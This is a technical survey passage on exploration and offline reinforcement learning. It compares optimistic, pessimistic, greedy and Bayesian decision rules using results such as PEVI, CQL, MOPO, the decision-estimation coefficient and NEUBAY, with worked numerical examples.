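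One difficulty is that the agent has to discover which arms are informative. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) gives an example with N arms that might be informative, only one of which is. The optimal plan uses only that one of the N, so C does not depend on N, but an agent that doesn't know which it is may have to try them all. In MDPs, earlier methods did not reach the optimal rate until the number of rounds was doubly exponential in the number of states. In the regret bound for Wagenmaker and Foster's algorithm, the extra regret from learning the plan is only polynomial in the number of states, but the algorithm can still need exponentially many rounds to reach the optimal rate.

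Jun and Zhang's agent uses pessimism to choose informative arms. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks one whose best arm has the lowest expected reward, then pulls the arms that would distinguish that hypothesis from those with a higher best expected reward. These are the right arms to pull if the pessimistic hypothesis is true, and pulling them tends to refute it if it is false. The method is for a finite set of hypotheses, and its regret need not grow with the number of arms. The agent is pessimistic only in choosing its experiments, and once all the remaining hypotheses have the same best arm, it pulls that arm.

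The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is a more general account of the price of information. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, define it for a model class and a current guess M̄ as

min over p, max over M, of the average of [regret under M − γ D²(M, M̄)]

Here p is the agent's probability distribution over decisions, and M is the model in the class that is worst for the agent. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how differently M and M̄ predict the result of the decision. The number γ sets how much regret the agent will accept to gain information. If the coefficient is small, the agent can choose p so that its observations would soon let it distinguish the guess from any model under which it loses a lot. The matching algorithm re-estimates the model in each round, solves for p and draws a decision from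 it.

For k separate arms, the coefficient is roughly k/γ, so total regret is at most about kT/γ plus γ times a term for the difficulty of estimation. Setting γ = √(kT) recovers the familiar √(kT) rate. Foster and Rakhlin stress that the coefficient also gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. In ordinary prediction, choosing the best-fitting model is nearly always reasonable, but the right way to explore depends on the model class.

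The upper and lower bounds do not always match. For linear bandits, the lower bound is √(dT), while the true rate is d√T. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves the theory but keeps the estimation term. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) attributes the loose dependence on d to that term.

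### Does planning for information make a wrong model more dangerous?

An agent that learns about one arm by pulling another relies on the model to connect them. This suggests that a wrong model would harm it more than an optimist, which pulls the arms it is considering. There is little direct evidence either way, so this argument rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Foster and colleagues and Wagenmaker and Foster assume realizability, and the linear-bandit simulations by Combes and colleagues and by Kirschner and colleagues draw rewards from the assumed model.

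In the three-arm example, suppose arm 3 has a true mean of 1.0001 instead of 0.9999, which makes it the best arm. No linear model fits all three means, and ε is about 0.0001. Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm starts with arms 1 and 2, because the model can predict arm 3's mean from theirs. Once its estimates are accurate, it explores only with arm 2, so it never tries arm 3 and loses 0.0001 per round indefinitely. The optimistic algorithm keeps trying arm 3, because it pulls arm 2 too few times to be certain of θ₂. In the long run, its estimate of θ₂ rises to 0.125, above the threshold of 1/16, and it settles on arm 3.

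The loss here is no larger than ε, but it can be much larger in problems where one action provides all the information. If the revealing action's code is wrong, the agent picks a worthless arm, and no hypothesis in its class can explain the result. An optimistic agent that tries the arms one by one would still find the winning arm.

Optimism is not always safer than pessimism. In Banerjee and Gopalan's two-arm example, the optimist settles on the wrong arm, and so would an agent that follows the lower bound. The only weight that fits arm 1's reward also makes arm 1 look best, so the optimal plan never pulls arm 2. OSSB's rule of pulling neglected arms offers some protection in such cases because it collects data regardless of the model's predictions. Jun and Zhang designed their algorithm to avoid such forced sampling, which is wasteful when the model is right.

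## Why is pessimism recommended for learning from a fixed dataset?

When an agent ranks actions by noisy estimates, the top action's value is often overestimated. An online agent discovers the error by trying the action, but an offline agent can't, so it has to allow for the error before it chooses. Pessimism does this by lowering the estimated values of actions with little data. The agent then needs good data on only one good policy, instead of on every policy it might choose.

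### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 rewards from an arm worth 1 and a single reward from each of 100 arms worth 0, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The good arm's average will be within a few hundredths of 1. The other estimates are unbiased, but the highest of them will be about 2.5 on average, so the greedy rule picks an arm worth 0 almost every time. A pessimistic rule with 95% bounds subtracts 3.9/√n from each average, which gives the good arm a score of about 0.88 and the highest of the others about −1.4.

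More data on the good arm would not fix the greedy rule. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that for any dataset size above 500, there is a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 on which the greedy rule loses nearly 0.3 on average. It loses this much even though about 91% of the data comes from the best arm.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain this effect, the "optimizer's curse", by an asymmetry between errors in the two directions. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f̂(x) its estimate and x* the best option. An agent that picks the highest estimate loses at most

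min over x of [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The minimum is small if at least one good option is not greatly underestimated, but the maximum is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. Underestimating a bad option does no harm, while overestimating one can be enough to make the agent choose it.

In an MDP, an agent chooses among policies, and twenty states with two actions each allow over a million of them. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and that a dataset contains little information about most policies. A greedy agent will therefore probably overrate some bad policy and choose it. This argument is about typical tasks and isn't a theorem, but it is consistent with the overestimation researchers have often observed in deep reinforcement learning.

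Their bound also shows what partial pessimism achieves. Let κ run from 0 (greedy) to 1 (fully pessimistic), and suppose the uncertainty about the best policy's value is 0.05 while the largest uncertainty about any policy's value is 0.8. The loss is then at most

(1 + κ) × 0.05 + (1 − κ) × 0.8

which is 0.85 for the greedy agent, about 0.48 halfway and 0.10 with full pessimism. The bound always favours κ = 1, although Buckman and colleagues say that the best setting generally lies in between.

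*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) addresses how far an agent must lower its estimates. It constructs the least pessimistic estimate of a policy's average reward whose chance of being too high shrinks at a chosen exponential rate as data accumulate. Computing this estimate exactly is NP-hard in general, and the running time of the paper's approximate method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

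### Why good data on one arm are enough

The inequality that gave an online pessimist little protection is more useful for a fixed dataset. Suppose every arm's true mean μ_j lies within b_j of its estimate m_j, and the pessimist picks arm i. For any other arm j,

μ_i ≥ m_i − b_i ≥ m_j − b_j ≥ μ_j − 2b_j

The middle step holds because arm i has the highest lower bound, and the other two steps hold because no estimate is off by more than its b. The pessimist therefore loses at most twice the best arm's b, however uncertain it is about the other arms. By the same reasoning, the greedy rule loses at most the best arm's b plus the chosen arm's b, and the chosen arm may have hardly any data. In the example with 101 arms, twice the good arm's b is about 0.25, while b for each of the others is 3.9.

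The inequality holds for every arm j, not only the best one. So even if the dataset has no record of the best arm, the pessimist does nearly as well as the best of the arms the data cover well.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express the quality of the data with a coefficient C*. In a bandit, C* = 4 means that the process that generated the data chose the best arm at least a quarter of the time. With N records, k arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimist's loss is at most

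2√(C* log(2k/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once N is at least 8C* log(1/δ). For 10,000 records, 100 arms, C* = 4 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.13. With 10,000 arms it rises only to 0.15.

For an MDP, C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. Earlier theory usually required this ratio to be bounded for every policy. Medical records cannot meet that requirement, because doctors avoid treatments they believe to be dangerous. Single-policy coverage requires only that, in each situation the best policy would encounter, doctors sometimes chose the treatment it would choose.

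Pessimism does not always make the best use of such data. If more than half of the records come from the best arm, an agent can ignore the rewards and pick the most common arm. For C* = 1.5, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on this rule's expected loss is below 0.003 after 100 records and falls exponentially, while the bound for pessimism falls only as 1/√N. But the most common arm can be a bad one when C* is above 2, and they proved that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. This problem does not arise in contextual bandits, where the agent sees one of several situations before choosing, and pessimism achieves the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithmic factors.

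Later work sharpened the results for MDPs. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a pessimistic planner comes within τ of the best expected total reward after about H⁴SC*/τ² recorded steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case. For 100 states, ten-step episodes, C* = 4 and τ = 1, this is about four million steps. An earlier method reached the same rate only when the dataset had more than H⁹SC* steps, or 400 billion in this example.

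Such worst-case figures can greatly overstate the loss on a particular problem. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, based the penalty on the estimated variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. The main term in their bound is the standard deviation of that sum divided by the square root of the expected number of records, added up along the best policy's path. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound for individual problems. If outcomes are deterministic and the data cover everything the agent could reach, the loss shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes.

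### Pessimistic value iteration

In an MDP, a chance overestimate at one step also inflates the value of the earlier actions that lead to it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) addresses this with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Like UCBVI, PEVI plans backwards from the last step, but at each step h it subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from the estimated value instead of adding a bonus. The penalty is larger where there is less data. PEVI then clips the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the maximum total reward over the remaining steps, and in each state picks the action with the highest resulting value.

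In the earlier example, where turning left gives a reward of 0.5 and turning right leads to a room with an untried action, PEVI assigns the room a value of 0 and turns left. If the dataset contained one record of that action, with a reward of 1, a greedy planner would turn right. PEVI would still turn left if the penalty were above 0.5.

Jin and colleagues justify the penalty by splitting the loss into three parts. Let Q̂_h(s, a) be the algorithm's estimate, and let ι_h(s, a) be the amount by which it falls short of the true expected reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If π̂ is the learned policy and π* the best one, the loss is the sum over all steps of

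−E_π̂[ι_h] + E_π*[ι_h] + E_π*[Q̂_h(s, π*) − Q̂_h(s, π̂)]

where E_π is the average over the states and actions that policy π visits.

- **Spurious correlation**, −E_π̂[ι_h], is the amount by which the estimates are too high along the learned policy's path. The errors that inflate the estimates also determine which path the policy takes, so they do not average out even if each estimate is unbiased.
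- **Intrinsic uncertainty**, E_π*[ι_h], is the amount by which the estimates are too low along the best policy's path. This path does not depend on the data, so there is no selection effect.
- **Optimisation error** is the cost of failing to pick the action with the highest estimate. PEVI always picks it, so this part is never positive.

Suppose that Γ_h is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action. Subtracting it then leaves no estimate too high, so spurious correlation can no longer add to the loss. Each estimate is too low by at most 2Γ_h, which gives

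loss ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[Γ_h]

This is the 2b inequality summed along the best policy's path. Records from outside that path do not enter the sum, so many poor decisions in the dataset do no harm if it also contains enough good ones. PEVI can therefore do much better than the policy that collected the data.

For a linear MDP, the penalty is β u(s, a), where u is the same measure of missing data as in LinUCB and β is of order dH, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss with K episodes of data is at most of order d^(3/2) H²/√K.

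Jin and colleagues call PEVI minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and the horizon. They proved that every algorithm has some linear MDP and dataset on which its loss is, on average, at least a constant fraction of Σ E_π*[u]. PEVI's upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of order β. Since β includes the factor dH, which is 200 with 10 features and 20 steps, the result establishes how the loss depends on the data but leaves its size quite uncertain. Using separate parts of the dataset for each step reduces the d in β to √d. Xiao and colleagues proved that greedy and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal in bandits, so minimax optimality does not distinguish pessimism from these alternatives.

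Jin and colleagues call the guarantee "assumption-free" because it requires no particular coverage from the dataset. But the proof that the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error assumes that the MDP is linear in the chosen features.

### Less pessimism with a general model class

PEVI lowers the estimate for each state and action separately, which can make it too cautious. Suppose a policy leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and only two models fit the data. The rooms are worth 0.2 and 0.8 under the first model, and 0.8 and 0.2 under the second. Taking the lowest value for each room gives the policy a score of 0.2, but it is worth 0.5 under both models. An agent using the separate lower bounds would reject it in favour of a certain reward of 0.4.

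*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism only to the value of the starting state. For each policy, the method keeps the value functions in the model class that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value these functions give, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example with two rooms, the score would be 0.5.

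To test a function f, the method compares f(s, a) with the recorded reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state under the policy. Part of the squared difference comes from random rewards and transitions, so the method subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves in predicting the same targets.

With n records, the loss compared with any well-covered policy is at most of order

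(V_max/(1 − γ)) × √(C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

where γ is the discount factor, V_max is the largest possible value, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies under consideration. The coefficient C measures how much larger the Bellman errors of functions in the class can be on the policy's path than on the data. It can be much smaller than Rashidinejad and colleagues' ratio, because two sets of states may look very different and still reveal the same errors. The policy that collected the data is always well covered, so the method can't do much worse than that policy.

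The guarantee needs two forms of realizability. The class must contain the value function of every policy under consideration, and it must satisfy completeness, which means applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Xie and colleagues bound the effect of small violations, but say that theory can avoid assuming completeness only in rare cases.

For linear functions and a small set of actions, the method needs fewer records than PEVI by a factor of order d. But it has to score every policy, which is rarely feasible. Xie and colleagues' practical version instead improves one policy gradually, and its general bound falls only as n^(−1/5). Halving that bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with four times for the ideal method.

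### Pessimism with neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning has no reliable equivalent of the penalty Γ, so practical methods use substitutes. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, changes the way the agent trains its network of Q-values. Besides fitting the Bellman equation, the network has to minimise

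w × (average Q-value of the policy's actions − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

where the weight w sets the strength of the pessimism. This lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain, and raises those of common actions. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for large enough w, the policy's estimated value is at most its true value. The estimates for individual actions can still be too high.

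In a bandit, one can solve for the resulting values exactly. CQL lowers the average reward of action a by

w × (π(a)/π_data(a) − 1)

where π(a) and π_data(a) are the frequencies of a under the policy and in the data. If the policy chooses equally between two actions that make up 90% and 10% of the data, then with w = 0.1 the common action gains 0.04 and the rare one loses 0.40. The formula contains proportions but no counts, so ten records and ten million records give the same penalty unless the designer reduces w. The penalty b in the 2b inequality shrinks automatically as data accumulate.

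This difference may explain a weakness of CQL. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that, on two simulated robots, CQL's performance fell as the share of random actions in a mixture of random and expert data rose. Random data make the expert's actions a smaller proportion of the total, so CQL penalises a policy more for following the expert. Adding random data to a fixed amount of expert data does not worsen PEVI's bound.

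Model-based methods instead learn to predict the next state and then train a policy inside the learned simulator. The danger is that the policy exploits places where the simulator is wrong. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaces each simulated reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λ e(s, a)

where e(s, a) estimates the simulator's error. Yu and colleagues proved that the penalised return is a lower bound on the policy's true return if e is never too small. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their most general argument sets λ at 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities, measured by total variation distance, then cancels nearly the largest reward a step can pay. In practice, designers tune λ and estimate e from an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline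 reinforcement learning* (2024) describes these estimates as heuristics that stand in for a true upper bound on the error.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published at about the same time, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If the simulator's prediction for a step is too uncertain, the simulated episode ends. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states if the reward justifies it.

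The early benchmark results were impressive but are weak evidence for pessimism itself. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) later found that implementation choices had large effects. For example, removing one feature of the policy network reduced performance by 17%. Yu and colleagues found that a model-based method without any penalty beat a standard model-free method on fixed datasets, so pessimism accounts for only part of MOPO's advantage over model-free methods.

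These penalties are still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents ensemble disagreement as the typical measure of uncertainty in such methods. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset includes the expert's own decisions. With valid error bounds and enough expert data, the 2b inequality would rule out this failure. The study's explanation of the theory likewise makes safe improvement conditional on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a suitable λ.

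## Is pessimism the only justified choice for a fixed dataset?

Pessimism is not the only justified choice for a fixed dataset. It does well when the dataset covers a good action, but not every dataset does. For bandits, Xiao and colleagues proved that optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case regret, and that no rule comes close to the lowest achievable regret on every problem. Preferring pessimism therefore requires a further assumption about either where the data came from or which mistakes matter most. Bayesian methods rely on a different assumption and often lead to less cautious choices.

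### A tie in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of rewards n_i recorded from each of k arms and let the true means lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A rule's worst-case regret is its highest expected simple regret over all these possible means. For a suitably small δ, every rule in the α family with α between −β and β has worst-case regret of at most

12 √(log(k/δ) / n_min)

where n_min is the count of the least-sampled arm. The bound still holds if the agent is optimistic about some arms and pessimistic about others. No rule of any kind can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min, so the whole family is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

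The least-sampled arm limits how well any rule can do, because its true value could be high or low. Suppose the data contain 10,000 rewards from arm A, averaging 0.5, and one very noisy reward from arm B. The pessimistic rule picks A, which loses 0.4 if B is worth 0.9. The optimistic rule picks B, which loses 0.4 if B is worth 0.1. The greedy rule can make either mistake, depending on the one reward from B. More data on A would not help any of the three rules.

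In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári (2025) found the same limit for an agent that starts with a dataset and then acts for only a few rounds. The smallest count in the dataset again sets a lower bound on every algorithm's worst-case regret.

### Which arms need good data

The three rules behave very differently on individual problems. The table gives the bound that Xiao and colleagues derived for each rule, with the arms numbered from best to worst. Δ_i is again arm i's gap, and L is log(k/δ). Each bound also includes a small extra term, δ.

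| Rule | Bound on expected regret | What makes the bound small |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | min over i of [Δ_i + √(8L/n_i)] | Plenty of data on one good arm |
| Optimist | min over i of [Δ_i + max over j > i of √(8L/n_j)] | Plenty of data on every arm worse than some good arm |
| Greedy | min over i of [Δ_i + √(2L/n_i) + max over j > i of √(2L/n_j)] | Both |

The pessimist's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose m of the k arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one reward each. The pessimist's bound is then the gap of the best well-sampled arm. The optimist's bound is at least the gap of the worst poorly sampled arm, because that arm could still have the highest upper bound. The pessimist's bound is therefore lower unless the well-sampled arms are exactly the m worst. With k = 10 and m = 5, only one of the 252 possible subsets consists of the five worst arms,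 so the pessimist's bound is lower with probability at least 251/252. With two arms and m = 1, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 1/2.

This result compares upper bounds, which exaggerate the difference because the optimist in this example does not always pick the worst of the five poorly sampled arms. If the ten means are evenly spaced and the optimist in effect picks at random among those five, a direct count shows that the pessimist has lower average regret on 240 of the 252 subsets. The true number is probably a little lower, since the optimist learns something from even one reward.

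Xiao and colleagues' simulations are consistent with the general picture. They used 100 arms with means spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The pessimistic rule did best when 30% of the data came from the best arm, or from the tenth-best, and the rest was spread evenly. The optimistic rule did best when the top arm or the top ten arms had very little data and the others had plenty. Each of these two rules was best on half of the two-armed problems. When a random half or quarter of the arms were well sampled, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both of the other rules approached 1 as the number of arms grew.

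Real datasets are rarely random in this way. If doctors mostly use the treatments that work, their data gives pessimism an even greater advantage. But optimism would work well for a company that has long records on its old products and only a handful of sales of several better new ones.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

In the long run, Lai and Robbins's online rule matches their lower bound on regret for every problem. Xiao and colleagues proved that no offline rule can do the equivalent. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret among rules whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum, which excludes a rule that always picks arm 1.

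The proof uses two problems that are mirror images of each other. Suppose the data contain 100 normally distributed rewards from each of two arms, with standard deviation 1. In one problem arm 1 is worth 1 and arm 2 is worth 0, and in the other the values are swapped. The argument has three steps:

1. Consider a rule that slightly favours arm 1, picking it unless arm 2's average is more than 0.1 higher. On the first problem, this rule fails only if the difference between the averages is off by 1.1, which is 7.8 standard errors. A rule that favours arm 2 does equally well on the second problem. Both rules are still nearly minimax optimal, so they count towards the benchmark.
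2. An agent that doesn't know which problem it faces can't favour the right arm on both. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses, implies that the best compromise is to pick the arm with the higher average. With equal counts, the optimist, the pessimist and the greedy rule all do this.
3. The compromise fails if the difference is off by 1, or 7.1 standard errors. This is about 210 times as likely as an error of 7.8 standard errors. With 400 rewards per arm and a bias of 0.05, the ratio is about 30,000, and it grows without limit.

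Xiao and colleagues describe this as "arbitrarily larger regret", but only the ratio of the regrets is large. With 100 rewards per arm, the compromise has an expected regret of about 8 × 10⁻¹³ and the biased rule about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, a difference too small to matter in practice. The regret of any nearly minimax rule is still at most of order 1/√n_min. The theorem rules out a way of ranking offline rules, but it doesn't show that any of them performs badly.

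### Why the minimax results do not conflict

Pessimism beats the greedy rule in Rashidinejad and colleagues' worst-case analysis but only ties with it in Xiao and colleagues'. Both results are correct, and they differ because the analyses take the worst case over different sets of problems.

Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow any arm to be the best. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the process that generated the data chooses the best arm with some minimum probability, and they let the coverage of the other arms vary. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 records come from arm A and one comes from arm B. With fixed counts, either arm may be the best, and no rule can protect against both possibilities. If Rashidinejad and colleagues' coefficient C* is at most 2, the process chose the best arm at least half the time, so A is almost certainly the best. The pessimist chooses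 A, while the optimist chooses B.

Under the coverage assumption, a high count is therefore evidence that an arm may be the best. The assumption is reasonable if competent people chose the actions in the data, but not if people chose them from habit or to save money. The agent can't verify the assumption from the counts alone, because that would require knowing which arm is best.

### Weighting problems by their difficulty

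Xiao and colleagues also looked for a criterion that would favour pessimism without assuming coverage. For each problem, they divide a rule's regret by E, the expected error of a good estimator that knows which arm is best and only has to predict its mean. They compare rules by their highest ratio over all problems. E is of order 1/√n*, where n* is the number of rewards from the best arm.

By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal. The 2b inequality limits its regret to roughly the uncertainty about the best arm, so its ratio is at most of order √(log n), where n is the total number of records. The ratios of the optimist and the greedy rule have no such limit. Suppose the best arm has a million recorded rewards and another arm, worth 0.1 less, has only one. The optimist's expected regret is at least 0.05 and the greedy rule's is at least 0.046, while E is only about 0.001. More data on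 the best arm reduces E without helping either rule.

If the counts are swapped, so that the best arm has one observed reward and the inferior arm has a million, the pessimist almost always picks the inferior arm and loses nearly 0.1. But E is now about 1, so the ratio is less than 0.1. The criterion weights this loss about a thousandth as much as an equal loss in the original problem.

A criterion that instead divides the regret by 1/√n_j, where j is the least-sampled of the inferior arms, would favour optimism. By Xiao and colleagues' bound, the optimist's ratio is then at most of order √(log n), while the swapped example makes the pessimist's ratio arbitrarily large. Choosing Xiao and colleagues' weighting therefore means judging it worse to miss a well-documented good action than a poorly documented one, so the weighting is not an independent reason for pessimism. Xiao and colleagues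 say that their result "only provides a characterization of pessimism".

A practical reason to favor pessimism is that good data on one good policy are usually easier to collect than good data on all the bad ones. But this reason depends on how people collect data, and it is clearer to express it directly as an assumption about which policies the data cover.

### Avoiding disappointment

Operations researchers have a different argument for pessimism. Distributionally robust optimisation scores each action by its lowest expected reward over all distributions close to the observed data. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) define disappointment as the chosen action being worth less than its estimate. They require the probability of disappointment to fall exponentially, at a chosen rate, as data accumulate. They proved that the least pessimistic way to meet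 this requirement is the robust method with relative entropy as the measure of closeness.

For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, this method gives the familiar lower confidence bound. The relative entropy between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means, so within a distance r the lowest possible mean is

sample mean − √(2r)

Setting r = log(k/δ)/n turns the penalty into β/√n, which is exactly the pessimist's penalty in the α family.

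*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2020) extends the argument to data that are not independent, such as the successive states of a Markov chain. The result requires the true distribution to belong to a known parametric family, which is a form of realizability.

The weakness of this argument is that disappointment covers only one kind of mistake. In the three-arm example, the pessimist picks arm A with a score of 0.55. If A is worth 0.60 and C is worth 0.90, the agent is not disappointed, but it has lost 0.30 by not picking C. A requirement that limits overestimates but ignores missed opportunities naturally leads to pessimism. Similarly, Gilboa and Schmeidler's classic result in decision theory derives worst-case reasoning from axioms that include aversion to uncertainty. These arguments suit someone who has to guarantee a minimum level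 of service, for example, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, someone who wants low regret needs a different argument.

### Averaging over models instead

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over models, updates it with the data and maximises expected reward under the posterior. If it chooses an arm only once, it picks the one with the highest posterior mean reward and subtracts nothing for uncertainty.

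A good prior can protect the agent against the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 101 arms, the good arm's average was close to 1, but the highest of the 100 single rewards from worthless arms was about 2.5. Suppose the agent's prior for every arm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The posterior mean of an arm with one reward is then a fifth of that reward, so the highest posterior mean among the worthless arms is about 0.5 and the agent picks the good arm. If the prior's standard deviation is 1 instead, that posterior mean is about 1.25 and the agent picks a worthless arm.

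*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) argues that penalising uncertainty is counterproductive if the aim is low regret under the posterior. In its example, a pessimist subtracts β standard deviations from each arm's posterior mean and picks the arm with the highest result. Arm 1 is known to be worth exactly 0, and every other arm has a mean of βσ and a standard deviation of σ. Every arm then has a lower bound of 0, and a pessimist that breaks ties in favour of arm 1 picks it. With β = 2, each rejected arm had a 98% chance of being better and would have earned 2σ more on average. Penalties derived from theory can be much larger, and the pessimistic method that the paper criticises sets β to about 10.7 for ten separate arms and 90% confidence.

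In their simulations, no value of β made that method better than picking the highest posterior mean. But they measured regret under the agent's own posterior, which assumes the prior is correct. They also accept that lower bounds suit the different aim of maximising the reward the agent can be confident of getting.

Their own algorithm can hedge by choosing at random. Suppose one of two arms is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent does not know which is which. Picking either arm risks a regret of 1. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected regret of 0.5, whichever arm is better. An agent that must limit its regret with 90% confidence should therefore randomise, even though it will learn nothing from the result.

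### Policies that adapt after training

The Bayesian argument for less caution is stronger when the agent acts many times after training. In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) consider a driver who learns routes from recorded trips. Most of the trips use the main road, and a few use a side street that may be faster. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street takes 15 if it is clear, but if it is blocked, the driver has to turn back and the whole trip takes 40. If the side street is equally likely to be clear or blocked, trying it takes 27.5 minutes on average. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, and a policy that can't turn back risks getting stuck on the side street.

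Ghosh and colleagues proved that the best Bayesian policy generally depends on what the agent has observed since training as well as on the current state. A policy that ignores these observations can do far worse, however pessimistic it is. Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and a policy whose inputs include a weight for each function. As the agent acts, APE-V gives more weight to the functions whose predictions match what happens.

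In a test on maze images, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes after training on 1,000 others, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. After training on 200 mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets mostly from simulated robots, the gains were small. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those datasets seldom leave the agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between. APE-V also doesn't cleanly test abandoning pessimism, because on D4RL it trains each value function with a pessimistic method.

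Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, went further and removed the penalty. In their simplest example, the agent acts for 100 rounds and chooses between one arm that gives an average reward of 0.5 and another that never appears in the data. An agent with a large enough penalty never tries the second arm. Their Bayesian agent tries it briefly, then keeps whichever arm is better. If ten trials are enough to decide, the agent loses 3 in total when the new arm is worth 0.2 and gains 30 when it is worth 0.8. Since the dataset contains nothing about the second arm, the agent's initial belief about it comes entirely from how the designers built and trained the ensemble.

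Ni and colleagues also proved that on some datasets the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. Their proof assumes that the posterior gives some probability to the true model.

Removing the penalty from a deep learning method brings back overestimated values. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, deals with this by using long simulated runs. A run of H steps estimates an action's value as

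sum of H discounted simulated rewards + γ^H × the value network's estimate at the end

and the network's estimate is the part most likely to be too high. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.05 after 300. To stop the simulator's own errors from building up, NEUBAY ends a run when its 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps. A stricter cutoff, which made the runs shorter, reduced the average score on 12 robot locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

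NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of these leads were statistically significant. The best pessimistic method had a higher average on each of the four benchmark groups, by 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion and by 64.9 to 28.8 on maze navigation. The results depended heavily on the data:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
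| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY isolates the effect of pessimism better than comparing different algorithms. On the 12 locomotion datasets, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, while the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one narrow dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. A penalty also doubled the score on one dataset of random, low-quality data, where we would expect pessimism to do harm based on the bandit example. Each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty.

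Choosing that penalty is harder in practice than in these experiments. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which a truly offline agent can't do. Researchers commonly tune the pessimistic methods this way too. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for poor or moderately broad data when the agent can adapt after training, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

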